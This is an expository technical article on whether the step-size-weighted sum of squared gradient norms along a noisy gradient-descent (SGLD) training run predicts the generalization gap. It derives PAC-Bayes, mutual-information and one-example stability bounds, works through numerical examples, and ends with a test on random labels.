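# Whether the accumulated squared gradient norm along a training trajectory predicts the generalization gap

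## The question, the training model and the quantities being summed

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is on each example. The goal is a low loss on new examples, but training can only lower the loss on the examples at hand. The generalization gap is the difference between these two losses, and a large gap is known as overfitting.

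Most training uses gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Beginning in 2017, a series of theorems gave upper bounds on the generalization gap that depend on the sum, over the whole run, of the squared gradient length times the step size. Whether this sum also predicts the gap of a real training run depends on which gradient is used and on what "predicts" means.

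### Training loss, test loss and the gap

The notation here follows Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. A dataset S holds n examples, z₁ to zₙ, which are independent draws from a data distribution μ. The loss of weights w on an example z is ℓ(w, z). Two averages of this loss matter:

- the empirical risk, or training loss, L_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w, zᵢ);
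- the population risk, L_μ(w), which is the expected loss on a fresh example from μ.

The generalization gap is L_μ(w) − L_S(w). Experimenters can't compute L_μ exactly because μ is unknown, so they estimate it by the test loss, the average loss over examples held out of training.

Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.0, 0.3 and 0.2 on its four training examples, and an average loss of 0.40 on a large test set. Its training loss is 0.15, so its generalization gap is about 0.25. A second model with a training loss of 0.35 and the same test loss has a gap of only 0.05, but it is no better on new data. The gap measures how much the training loss underestimates the loss on new data, and a model that ignores its training data has an expected gap of zero.

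The loss that training minimizes has to be differentiable, but experiments often report the plain error rate. Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, distinguish the two losses. Their gradients come from the training objective, while the generalization gap can refer to the error rate.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, give two reasons to predict the gap even though a test set can measure it, namely guarantees for safety-critical uses and the design of better models. They require that a predictor have no access to held-out data. Classical theory offered predictors based on the whole family of functions a model could represent. These are too coarse for neural networks because a standard network can fit even completely random labels, as Mou, Wang and colleagues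 (2017) point out in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*. Since the network always has the capacity to overfit, an explanation of why real runs overfit less has to use something about the run.

### Gradient steps with added noise

The theorems mostly concern stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) describes as the most popular algorithm in this line of work. It is gradient descent with random noise on top:

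wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η gₖ + √(2η/β) ξₖ

Here wₖ is the vector of weights after k steps, η is the step size, and gₖ is the gradient of the average loss over either all n examples (the full batch) or a small random subset (a minibatch). The vector ξₖ contains a standard Gaussian number for each weight, drawn anew at every step. A larger inverse temperature β means less noise. With η = 0.01 and β = 10,000, the noise added to each weight at every step has a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Raising β to a million cuts that to 0.00014, and as β goes to infinity the update becomes ordinary gradient descent.

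With the full-batch gradient, one can shrink η while taking proportionally more steps. The limit is a continuous random path, the Langevin diffusion:

dw = −∇L_S(w) dt + √(2/β) dB

where t is the accumulated step size and B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of adding independent Gaussian nudges. The variance of Brownian motion grows in proportion to time, which is why the noise variance in the discrete update is proportional to η. Under suitable conditions the diffusion settles into a fixed distribution over weights with density proportional to exp(−β L_S(w)), the Gibbs distribution, which favours weights with low training loss. The continuous version makes proofs shorter. Its guarantees do not carry over to SGLD automatically, though, and Mou and colleagues prove the discrete case separately.

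### Why theory adds noise

Full-batch gradient descent without noise, run from a fixed starting point, takes each dataset to exactly one final weight vector. Changing a single example generally changes that vector, and the two points do not overlap. With noise, a run on S instead produces a probability distribution over weights, and we can ask how far that distribution is from another.

KL divergence is the usual measure of how much two distributions differ. For distributions P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense because it depends on the order of the distributions. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 nats and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. KL(P‖Q) is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when P can produce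 an outcome that has zero probability under Q, as happens with two noiseless runs that end at different points.

The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance s² in every direction and centres a distance δ apart is δ²/(2s²). If two SGLD steps start from the same weights but their gradients differ by a vector v, their centres lie η‖v‖ apart and the variance is 2η/β, so the divergence is (βη/4)‖v‖². This formula gives the resulting bounds their squared gradients weighted by step size and their factor β, which makes them looser as the noise gets smaller.

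Mou and colleagues illustrate the reason for the noise with a training loss that has two valleys separated by a ridge. If a noiseless run passes close to the ridge, changing one example can shift the ridge slightly and send the run into the other valley. They call this "fence-sitting". With Gaussian noise, the run falls into one valley or the other at random, and a slight shift of the ridge changes the probabilities only slightly.

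*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) notes that injected noise changes the algorithm and may affect training performance. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) goes further, stating that noise hurts in practice and leaves the training data underfitted. Engineers ordinarily train without injected noise, but *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2018) states that its results do not apply to plain stochastic gradient descent, because its proof needs an independent noise term in every update.

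### Priors, and the principle behind the bounds

The second distribution in the comparison is usually a prior, which is a reference distribution over weights or whole runs that does not depend on the training set. It need not express anyone's belief and can be, for example, the Gaussian from which training draws its starting weights. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021) observe in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* that a prior may even depend on the data distribution μ, as long as it does not depend on the particular sample S. The distribution that training produces from S is called the posterior.

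All the bounds rest on the principle that the gap is small if the final weights depend little on the particular dataset. In the extreme case, the weights are chosen independently of S, so the training examples are no different from fresh examples and the expected gap is zero. Three formal versions of the principle measure dependence differently.

*PAC-Bayes* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds use the KL divergence from the posterior to a prior. They limit the gap averaged over the randomness of training, and they hold with high probability over the draw of the dataset. The version used in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) grows with the square root of KL/n.

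*Mutual information* bounds also concern the gap averaged over datasets. The mutual information I(S; W) between the dataset S and the final weights W is the KL divergence averaged over datasets, using the prior that makes this average smallest. That prior is the average of the posteriors over all datasets. Xu and Raginsky prove that the expected gap is at most √(2σ² I(S; W)/n), where σ measures how widely the loss varies between examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ can be 1/2. With 50,000 examples, 1,000 nats of mutual information then give a bound of 0.1. With 100,000 nats the bound is 1, which is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules nothing out, because no gap can exceed 1.

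*Algorithmic stability*, in the uniform form due to Bousquet and Elisseeff, measures how much replacing one training example can change the expected loss on any example. If the change is never more than ε, the expected generalization gap is at most ε.

### Three different sums

Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on training example i at the current weights, and ḡ for the average of g₁ to gₙ, which is the full-batch gradient. There are two natural ways to get a squared length out of these vectors. One can average first and then square, or square first and then average. The second result is never smaller, and the difference is the variance of the gradients between examples:

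(1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² = ‖ḡ‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖²

If three examples have gradients (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), their average gradient is (2, 2), with squared length 8. The individual gradients have squared lengths 9, 9 and 18, which average 12. Their deviations from (2, 2) are (1, −2), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), with squared lengths 5, 5 and 2, which average 4. The average squared length of the gradients, 12, is therefore the squared length of their average, 8, plus the average squared deviation, 4. Multiplying each of these three quantities by η and adding over all steps of a run gives the three sums.

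| Sum | What each step adds | In the example, with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch sum | η ‖ḡ‖² | 0.08 |
| Variance sum | η (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² | 0.04 |
| Per-example sum | η (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² | 0.12 |

The sums can behave differently. If a training set has two examples, with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the full-batch gradient is zero but the average squared length of the per-example gradients is 1. A run that stays at such a point adds nothing to its full-batch sum, while its per-example sum keeps growing. All three sums stop growing only where every example's gradient is zero, as happens when a network fits each training example perfectly.

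The value for minibatches falls in between. If the algorithm draws b examples at random with replacement, the expected squared length of the minibatch gradient is ‖ḡ‖² plus the variance divided by b. In the three-vector example, this equals 12 for b = 1, 10 for b = 2, and close to 8 for large b. So if a paper sums the squared lengths of the gradients its algorithm used, the total depends on the batch size.

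Published bounds use all of these quantities. The PAC-Bayes bound of Mou and colleagues contains the gradient that the algorithm follows, which for the Langevin diffusion is the full-batch gradient. The bound of Li and colleagues contains the per-example quantity, even for training with full-batch steps, because their argument depends on what one example contributes. Other bounds depend on a sum of gradient variances, according to the survey of earlier work in *Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics* (2022). Neu and colleagues also use the term gradient variance, but they measure deviations from the gradient of the population risk instead of from ḡ, so their quantity is not the variance sum defined above. They call their notion of variance non-standard.

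Differences in notation can also cause confusion. Many papers write the weight on each squared gradient as the squared step size divided by a noise variance. For SGLD, this weight is η²/(2η/β) = βη/2, which gives the sums above with an extra factor of β. Li and colleagues define their noise parameter as twice the variance, so their weight is βη/4.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

A quantity can predict the gap by giving an upper bound on it, by ranking runs in the order of their gaps, or by coming close to the gap's actual size. Success at one does not imply success at another. Here are three invented runs and three invented predictors:

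| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Predictor A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Predictor B | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Predictor C | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Predictor A is a valid upper bound on the gap in every run, but it predicts the smallest gap for the run where the gap is largest. Predictor B ranks the runs in the correct order but isn't an upper bound in any of them. Predictor C is within 0.01 of the true gap in every run, but falls below it in run 2.

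A theorem can prove only the upper bound, and only under its assumptions. Whether a predictor ranks runs correctly has to be tested by experiment. Jiang and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of runs that a predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A τ of 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is perfect reversal. They also show that a good score can mislead, because a setting such as depth or batch size can change both the predictor and the gap even when the predictor has no effect on the gap. In their collection of trained networks, an imaginary predictor that reflects only a network's depth, and guesses at random between networks of equal depth, would reach a τ of 0.362. When they instead varied one training setting at a time and averaged the results, its score fell to 0.11. As for the size of the gap, they wrote in 2019 that almost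 all existing bounds were vacuous on the deep-learning tasks of the day.

An experiment with SGLD shows that the three meanings can differ in real training runs. In *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models*, Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues (2025) trained small diffusion models on a four-dimensional mixture of nine Gaussians. Diffusion models generate data by learning to reverse a gradual addition of noise. They used full-batch gradients, several noise levels and ten random seeds, and compared the measured gap with √(ηβG/n), where G is the average squared gradient norm over the run. For a fixed number of steps and a fixed β and n, this quantity is proportional to the square root of the full-batch sum. The theorem behind it gives an upper bound on the gap. The quantity correlated well with the gap, especially at high β, but its values were of a larger order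 of magnitude. Some of the correlation may come from the dataset size and the step size rather than the gradients, since the experiment varied both and both appear in the formula.

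## How squared gradients add up to a bound on the gap

Dupuis and colleagues compared the quantity √(ηβG/n) with the measured gap of their diffusion models. This quantity comes from comparing the training run with an imaginary run that starts from the same distribution of weights and adds the same amount of noise at every step, but has no gradient. Because the imaginary run uses no data, the distribution of its weights can serve as the prior. The proof calculates the KL divergence between the two runs one step at a time, adds up the steps, and converts the total into a bound on the gap.

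### The cost of one step

Suppose the real run has reached weights w, where the full-batch gradient is g. The real run's next weights follow a Gaussian distribution with centre w − ηg and variance 2η/β in every direction. The imaginary run's next weights from the same w follow a Gaussian with the same variance but centre w.

The KL divergence between two such steps is (βη/4)‖v‖², where v is the difference between their gradients. The imaginary run has no gradient, so v is simply g:

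KL(one step) = (β/4) η‖g‖²

The formula comes from the log ratio of the two densities at the new weights x. For Gaussians with centres a and b and a shared variance s², this ratio is

(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2s²)

When x comes from the Gaussian centred at a, ‖x − a‖² averages ds², where d is the number of weights, and ‖x − b‖² averages ds² + ‖a − b‖². The ds² terms cancel, which leaves ‖a − b‖²/(2s²).

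With η = 0.01, β = 1,000 and a gradient of length 0.5, the step contributes 0.625 nats. For a given gradient length, this amount doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for a model with a billion weights as for one with ten.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a fixed factor at each step, adds nothing to the bound. The imaginary run can shrink its weights by the same factor, so the centres of the two Gaussians still differ only by ηg.

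With minibatches, the next weights given w follow a mixture of Gaussians, one for each minibatch the algorithm might draw. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence is at most the average divergence of its components. That average is (β/4)η times the expected squared length of the minibatch gradient, so smaller batches increase the bound.

### From single steps to the whole run

The probability density of a whole path, w₀ to w_K, is the density of the starting point times the density of each step given the weights before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The KL divergence between two distributions over paths is therefore the divergence between their starting points plus the average cost of every step, a fact known as the chain rule. Both runs here start from the same distribution, so the first term is zero and

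KL(path) = (β/4) Σₖ η E‖gₖ‖²

The average E is over the randomness of the real run, so the gradients are taken along the actual training trajectory. With full-batch gradients, the right-hand side is β/4 times the expected full-batch sum. A single run gives one sample of that sum, and averaging over repeated runs with fresh noise gives a better estimate of its mean.

A generalization bound needs only the divergence between the final weights. Dropping the earlier part of each path cannot increase a KL divergence, because any method of telling two distributions apart by their final weights also works on someone who has the whole path. This is the data-processing inequality:

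KL(final weights) ≤ KL(path)

Dupuis and colleagues use the same two steps, the data-processing inequality and then the chain rule, in their proof for SGLD without weight decay.

This inequality can be exact or very loose. For example, a model with a single weight and the loss ℓ(w, z) = zw has gradient z everywhere. Suppose both runs start at zero. If every example has z = 1, K steps move the centre of the distribution by ηK, while the noise builds up a variance of 2ηK/β. The divergence between the final weights is (ηK)²/(4ηK/β) = (β/4)ηK, which equals the divergence between the paths. If the algorithm instead alternates between two examples, z = 1 and z = −1, the movements cancel after an even number of steps, and the final weight has the same distribution as in the imaginary run. The divergence between the final weights is then zero, but the sum over the path is still (β/4)ηK.

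*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel et al., 2025) bounds the final divergence using the distribution the process settles into rather than the path it takes, so the bound contains no sum of gradients.

### The continuous version

The same calculation works for the Langevin diffusion. Write Δ for the movement of the weights in one SGLD step. Substituting it into the log ratio above gives

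log ratio of one step = −(β/2) g·Δ − (β/4) η‖g‖²

Adding these terms and letting η shrink to zero gives Girsanov's formula. If P is the distribution over paths of the Langevin diffusion and Q is the distribution for the same noise without a gradient, then along a path w

log (dP/dQ) = −(β/2) ∫ ∇L_S(w)·dw − (β/4) ∫ ‖∇L_S(w)‖² dt

On a real training path, dw consists of −∇L_S dt plus noise. The noise part of the first integral averages to zero, and the rest contributes +(β/2)∫‖∇L_S‖² dt. The second integral takes half of this away:

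KL(P‖Q) = (β/4) ∫₀ᵀ E‖∇L_S(w_t)‖² dt

where T is the total training time, or the number of steps times the step size in the discrete version. Girsanov's theorem requires a technical condition which rules out gradients that grow too violently, and which always holds if the gradient has a bounded length. *Annealed Underdamped Langevin Dynamics* (2026) states the result together with the data-processing step, and includes the divergence between the starting distributions. That extra term matters if the training run starts from weights that already depend on the dataset.

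The discrete sum holds for SGLD at any step size and has no discretization error, so analyzing SGLD doesn't require the continuous version. Girsanov's formula is more useful for comparing two processes that both move in continuous time. *Non-convex learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky, 2017) uses it to measure how far SGLD strays from the Langevin diffusion on the same data. Both processes follow gradients, and the integral contains the squared difference between those gradients, again with the factor β/4. A reference run can therefore follow gradients too, and following a good data-free guess at the gradient makes the integral smaller. Later papers used this to get better bounds.

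*Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) also uses Girsanov's theorem to calculate the divergence for the Langevin diffusion. Its bounds cover a set of weights at once, rather than only the weights at the end of training.

### From KL divergence to the generalization gap

G(w) denotes the gap L_μ(w) − L_S(w) at weights w. If we fix w before drawing the dataset S, L_S(w) is an average of n independent losses with mean L_μ(w), so G(w) is typically of order Σ/√n, where Σ measures the spread of the losses. This argument doesn't apply to trained weights, because training selects them for low loss on the examples in S.

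PAC-Bayes theory transfers the guarantee from the prior to the trained weights, at a price set by the KL divergence. The tool is an inequality of Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any function φ of the weights:

E_posterior[φ] ≤ KL(posterior‖prior) + log E_prior[exp(φ)]

A convenient choice is φ = nG²/(4Σ²). At fixed weights, the average of exp(φ) over datasets is at most √2 under the assumption stated below. The prior does not depend on the dataset, so the same limit applies after averaging over the prior as well. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset, the last term is no more than log(√2/δ). Since the square of an average is at most the average of the square, rearranging gives

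E_posterior[G] ≤ 2Σ √((KL + log(3/δ)) / n)

Dupuis and colleagues use this form for Markov algorithms, with the negligible difference that they have a 3 where the short argument above gives √2.

The assumption behind it is that the loss is *sub-Gaussian*. For a fresh example Z, every weight vector w and every real number λ,

E[exp(λ(ℓ(w, Z) − L_μ(w)))] ≤ exp(λ²Σ²/2)

A Gaussian variable with standard deviation Σ satisfies this with equality, so in effect the assumption makes extreme losses no more likely than they would be under that Gaussian. Any loss between 0 and 1 qualifies with Σ = 1/2, and the factor 2Σ then disappears. Inserting the sum over the training run gives the basic result for such losses. With probability at least 1 − δ over the dataset,

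E[L_μ(w_K) − L_S(w_K)] ≤ √( ((β/4) Σₖ η E‖gₖ‖² + log(3/δ)) / n )

where the Σₖ on the right is an ordinary sum over steps, and both averages are over the randomness of training. Apart from the averages, everything on the right comes from the training run and its settings, and no held-out data is necessary.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has no upper limit, and a single Σ has to work for all weights. Applying the bound to the error rate avoids this problem, even if the gradients come from cross-entropy. For diffusion models, Dupuis and colleagues say that whether the assumption holds depends on both the dataset and the architecture. They expect it to hold in simple settings such as image datasets, but they do not know Σ, which they suggest is one possible reason their computed values were on a different scale from the measured gap.

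### What the noise level does to the bound

For example, suppose a classifier is trained on n = 50,000 examples with a full-batch sum of 2, and δ = 0.05, so the bound holds for at least 95% of datasets. A sum of 2 is realistic because, with very small steps and no noise, the full-batch sum equals the fall in the training loss, and a ten-class classifier that initially gives every class equal probability starts with a cross-entropy of about 2.3.

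At β = 1,000, the KL divergence is at most 1,000 × 2/4 = 500 nats. The term log(3/0.05) adds about 4.1, and √(504.1/50,000) is about 0.10, so the average test error is at most about ten percentage points above the average training error. The table gives the bound at other noise levels. For simplicity, it keeps the sum at 2, although in a real run the noise would also change the gradients.

| β | KL divergence, at most | Bound on the gap |
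|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.32 |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 3.16 |

The confidence level has little effect on the bound. At β = 1,000, requiring the bound to hold for all but one dataset in a million raises it only from 0.100 to 0.101. The noise level has a much larger effect, and the bound becomes vacuous once β reaches about 4n divided by the full-batch sum, which is 100,000 in this example.

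As the noise vanishes, the bound goes to infinity. Training still has to lower the loss by roughly the same amount, and the full-batch sum stays close to that amount, so the gradients do not shrink to compensate. Each step moves the weights about as far as before, with less random scatter to hide the movement. In the limit, subtracting two successive weight vectors recovers the gradient exactly. In the imaginary run the difference would be zero, so the two paths become perfectly distinguishable and their KL divergence is infinite.

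None of this implies that the gap itself grows. The bound grows partly because of the method of proof, which uses the divergence between paths. If the starting weights are random, the final weights of a noiseless run still follow a spread-out distribution after a finite time, and their divergence from the prior can be finite even though the divergence between paths is infinite. This does not hold if the starting weights are fixed.

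The Gaussian mixture experiment by Dupuis and colleagues falls mostly outside this limit. They set β to 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ and used 512 to 8,192 training examples. With 8,192 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound would drop below 1 only if the full-batch sum were under about 3.3 at β = 10⁴, 0.033 at 10⁶, and 0.0000033 at 10¹⁰. Their loss does not have that range, so these thresholds are only a rough guide, but no ordinary training run could meet the condition at β = 10¹⁰, the lowest noise level.

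The correlation they found at high β is compatible with this, because bounds around 300 can rank runs by generalization gap as well as bounds around 0.3 can.

### The first two versions of the bound

Mou and colleagues published the PAC-Bayes version in July 2017. Analyses of noisy training had commonly relied on a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on the gradient's length for any weights and any example. Replacing every squared gradient with L² turns the sum into L²T. Suppose the classifier above took 10,000 steps of size 0.01, so that T = 100, and that L = 10. Then L²T is 10,000, while the actual full-batch sum was 2. At β = 1,000, using L²T raises the bound from 0.10 to 7.1. Mou and colleagues argue that L can be very large in multi-layer networks, while the gradients usually shrink as a successful run approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

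Their theorem still assumes that a Lipschitz constant L exists, but the bound depends on L only through the logarithm of a logarithm, so its size hardly matters. Unlike the path argument above, their proof tracks how the KL divergence between the current weights and a Gaussian prior changes over time. One inequality in the proof contains a free constant. For the continuous diffusion, one choice of this constant reproduces the factor β/4. They chose another, which doubles the factor to β/2 but discounts early gradients exponentially when training includes weight decay. Their discrete theorem has a factor of β.

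Pensia and colleagues followed in January 2018 with a version based on mutual information. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) credits them with being the first to notice how well the chain rule and the data-processing inequality suit iterative algorithms. They begin by replacing the final weights with the whole path, which can only increase the mutual information with the dataset, and then split the total into steps. The information gained in one step is the entropy of the new weights given the old ones, minus the entropy of the noise alone. (Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.) If the gradient has length at most L and the noise has variance σ² per weight, the mean squared movement in a step is at most η²L² + dσ². A Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given mean squared length, which leads to

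I(S; W) ≤ Σₖ (d/2) log(1 + η²L²/(dσ²))

Since log(1 + x) is at most x, each step contributes no more than η²L²/(2σ²). For SGLD this is (β/4)ηL², the same cost as before but with L in place of the measured gradient. The resulting bound on the expected gap, with R as the sub-Gaussian constant, is

|expected gap| ≤ √( (R²/n) Σₖ η²L²/σ² )

The logarithmic form grows more slowly as the noise approaches zero, but it again depends on the number of weights. In a model with a million weights, each halving of σ² eventually adds about 350,000 nats per step, far too many for the bound to be useful with a dataset of 50,000 examples.

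Measured gradients can also replace L in the mutual-information approach. Mutual information is the average KL divergence from the best possible prior, so it is no larger than the average divergence from the imaginary run. That average divergence is β/4 times the full-batch sum averaged over datasets. If the full-batch sum averages 2 in the running example, the expected gap is at most √(500/100,000), or about 0.07.

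Both versions shrink in proportion to 1/√n when the sum and the noise level stay the same, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. The PAC-Bayes bound includes a log(3/δ) term so that it holds on all but a fraction δ of datasets. The high-probability result of Pensia and colleagues instead divides the mutual information by δ. With 500 nats, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.63, compared with 0.10 from PAC-Bayes. However, it applies to the weights from a single run, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound applies to the average over many runs on the same dataset.

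The path argument also lets Pensia and colleagues cover a range of algorithms. Their bound applies to the average of all weight vectors from training as well as to the last one, since both are functions of the path. The algorithm may draw examples unevenly or without replacement, as long as the choice does not depend on the current weights. It may also clip its gradients, shortening any longer than L, which guarantees the assumed limit on their length. The noise does not have to be Gaussian, although Gaussian noise gives the tightest result. The bound on the mutual information doubles for a noisy version of training with momentum, in which each step also carries over part of the previous movement.

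Their main example is SGLD with step size c/k at step k and noise variance equal to the step size. After K steps, the bound is (RL/√n) √(c log K + c), which grows extremely slowly. With R = 1/2, L = 10, c = 1 and 50,000 examples, it is only 0.09 after a million steps. But the noise is large. A variance equal to the step size corresponds to β = 2, which gives 500 times as much noise variance per step as the β = 1,000 setting at the same step size.

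## Changing one training example: a faster rate and a test on random labels

The bounds so far compare real training with an imaginary run that follows no gradient. Every step of real training therefore adds to the divergence between the two, even if training on almost any other dataset would have produced the same step. Li and colleagues instead compare the real run with a run on the same dataset with one example blanked out. These two runs follow nearly the same gradients, and the resulting bound on the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n if the gradients and the noise stay the same as n grows. This bound contains the per-example sum instead of the full-batch sum.

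Mou and colleagues had already reached a rate of 1/n with a stability argument, but their bound uses the Lipschitz constant L where Li and colleagues use measured gradients. Li and colleagues call their method Bayes-stability because it combines a PAC-Bayes prior with the idea of changing one example, which comes from algorithmic stability.

### The cost of one example

Suppose two datasets of n examples differ only in their last example. In the first, it is an ordinary example z. In the second, it is a blank, an artificial example whose loss is zero for all weights. Let g_z be the gradient of the training loss on z. At the same weights, the two full-batch gradients differ by exactly g_z/n, because the blank's gradient is zero and the shared examples' gradients cancel.

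Putting this difference into the formula for the divergence between two SGLD steps, (βη/4)‖v‖², gives

KL(one step) = (β/4) η ‖g_z‖² / n²

With n = 50,000, η = 0.01, β = 1,000 and a g_z of length 10, the two full-batch gradients are 0.0002 apart. The step adds 0.0000001 nats, compared with 0.625 nats for the step calculated in the previous section.

The chain rule and the data-processing inequality work as before, so the divergence between the final weights of the two runs is at most

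(β/(4n²)) Σₖ η E‖g_z‖²

where the average is over the run that includes z.

### From one example to the gap

The training loss on z is computed with weights from a run that included z. If the blank replaces z in that run, the weights don't depend on z, so z can serve as a fresh example. The gap therefore depends on how much the loss on z changes when z is included in the dataset, and the KL divergence limits that change.

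By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event differ by at most √(KL/2), so the averages of a loss between 0 and C differ by at most C√(KL/2). Adding z can change both the loss on z and the population risk, so the gap includes two such differences. Li and colleagues bound each by 2C√(KL/2), twice what is necessary for a loss in this range, which gives a total of 2C√(2KL).

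Their prior is the distribution of final weights from runs with a blank, averaged over the other n − 1 examples. It is valid because it does not depend on the sample S. KL divergence is convex, so this averaging cannot increase it.

Any of the n examples could have been the one to go. As long as the algorithm does not depend on their order, the argument applies equally to each, and averaging over them replaces ‖g_z‖² with the average squared gradient length over the training set. For full-batch SGLD and a loss between 0 and C, the result is

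expected gap ≤ (√2 C/n) √(β × expected per-example sum)

Li and colleagues write the constant as 2√2 because they define the noise level differently. This version of the theorem has no condition on the step size. For the error rate, C = 1.

If the classifier from the previous section, with 50,000 examples, β = 1,000 and a full-batch sum of 2, has a per-example sum of 200, then β times the per-example sum is 200,000, its square root is about 447, and the bound on the expected gap in error rate is 0.013. The mutual-information bound with the full-batch sum was 0.07. At β = 1,000,000, if the sums stay the same, the new bound is 0.40 and the old one is 2.2. Less noise still loosens the new bound, but the noise must be far lower than with the old bound before it becomes vacuous.

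Setting the two formulas equal shows that the new bound is smaller only if the per-example sum is less than n/16 times the full-batch sum. With 50,000 examples, n/16 is 3,125.

Both sides of the inequality are averages over datasets and over the randomness of training. An expected gap of 0.01 could mean a gap of 0.2 on one dataset in twenty and no gap on the others, so the theorem, unlike the PAC-Bayes bound, gives no guarantee for the particular dataset used for training. *Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics* includes a high-probability version of a closely related stability bound.

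The same proof gives a variant of the bound if the divergence is measured in the opposite direction. This variant uses the gradients of fresh examples, which the run never trained on, instead of those of the training examples. Since the proof compares whole paths, the bound also covers an average of the weights over the run, or the weights with the lowest training loss. Li and colleagues extend the method to momentum and to some kinds of non-Gaussian noise. They also use a log-Sobolev inequality to get a bound that stops growing with training time, which the next section explains.

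### What minibatches require

With batches of b examples, z affects a step only if the algorithm draws it, which happens with probability b/n. When it does, z moves the centre of the next step by η‖g_z‖/b, much further than in full-batch training. Averaging the cost over all possible batches gives

(β/4) η ‖g_z‖² / (nb)

which is n/b times the full-batch cost. For batches of 128 from 50,000 examples, the cost is about 390 times as large, and the bound on the gap is about 20 times as large.

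Li and colleagues avoid most of this loss. Someone who sees only the new weights does not know which batch the algorithm drew. If the noise is large compared with the differences between batch gradients, the Gaussians for all the batches overlap almost completely, and a shift in the few whose batches contain z is hard to detect. Each step's contribution is then again proportional to 1/n², whatever the batch size.

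The proof needs batches of at most n/2 examples and a step size no larger than σ/(20L), where σ² is twice the noise variance and L limits the length of every example's gradient. For SGLD, the second condition becomes

η ≤ 1/(100βL²)

With β = 1,000 and L = 10, the largest permitted step is 0.0000001, which is 100,000 times smaller than the step of 0.01 in the examples above. The constant in the bound also rises, from √2 to about 4.06. The limit L need not hold for all weights. Li and colleagues note that the largest gradient of any training example at the current weights can replace it, and that clipping the gradients relaxes the condition further.

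### Why the full-batch sum cannot tell true labels from random ones

Training a network on random labels is a severe test for any predictor of the generalization gap. The network can memorize the labels, but this doesn't help it classify new examples. With ten equally common classes, a network that has done so has a training error of zero and a test error of 90%.

The full-batch sum fails this test in training with very small steps and no noise, known as gradient flow. The weights then move according to dw/dt = −∇L_S(w), so the training loss changes at the rate

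dL_S/dt = ∇L_S · dw/dt = −‖∇L_S‖²

Integrating over the run gives

∫₀ᵀ ‖∇L_S(w_t)‖² dt = L_S(w₀) − L_S(w_T)

This is why the full-batch sum equals the fall in training loss, as assumed in the previous section. Noise adds a term that depends on the loss's curvature. A ten-class classifier whose loss falls from ln 10 to zero has a full-batch sum of ln 10, or about 2.30, whether the labels are true or random and however long the run takes.

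A bound that depends only on this sum, the noise level and n therefore has the same value for both runs. The bound must be at least 0.9 to hold for the random labels, so it is at least 0.9 for the true labels too, even if the real gap there is 0.02.

The same restriction doesn't apply to the per-example sum, because it also includes the variance sum, which must account for any difference between the two runs. If all examples had the same gradient throughout training, the variance sum would be zero and the per-example sum would also be 2.30. If their gradients were instead equally long but at right angles to each other, the squared length of the average gradient would be 1/n of the average squared length. The per-example sum would then be 2.30n, or about 115,000 for 50,000 examples.

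Real training sets presumably fall between these cases. The gradients from two pictures of cats tend to point in similar directions when the labels are true. With random labels, similar pictures often have different labels and their gradients oppose each other, so the loss falls slowly while the individual gradients stay large.

The faster rate of 1/n holds only if the per-example sum does not grow with the dataset. In the right-angle case the sum is 2.30n, and substituting this into the theorem gives √(4.6β/n) for the error rate, which again shrinks only as 1/√n. At β = 1,000 this is 0.30, four times the mutual-information bound for the same run.

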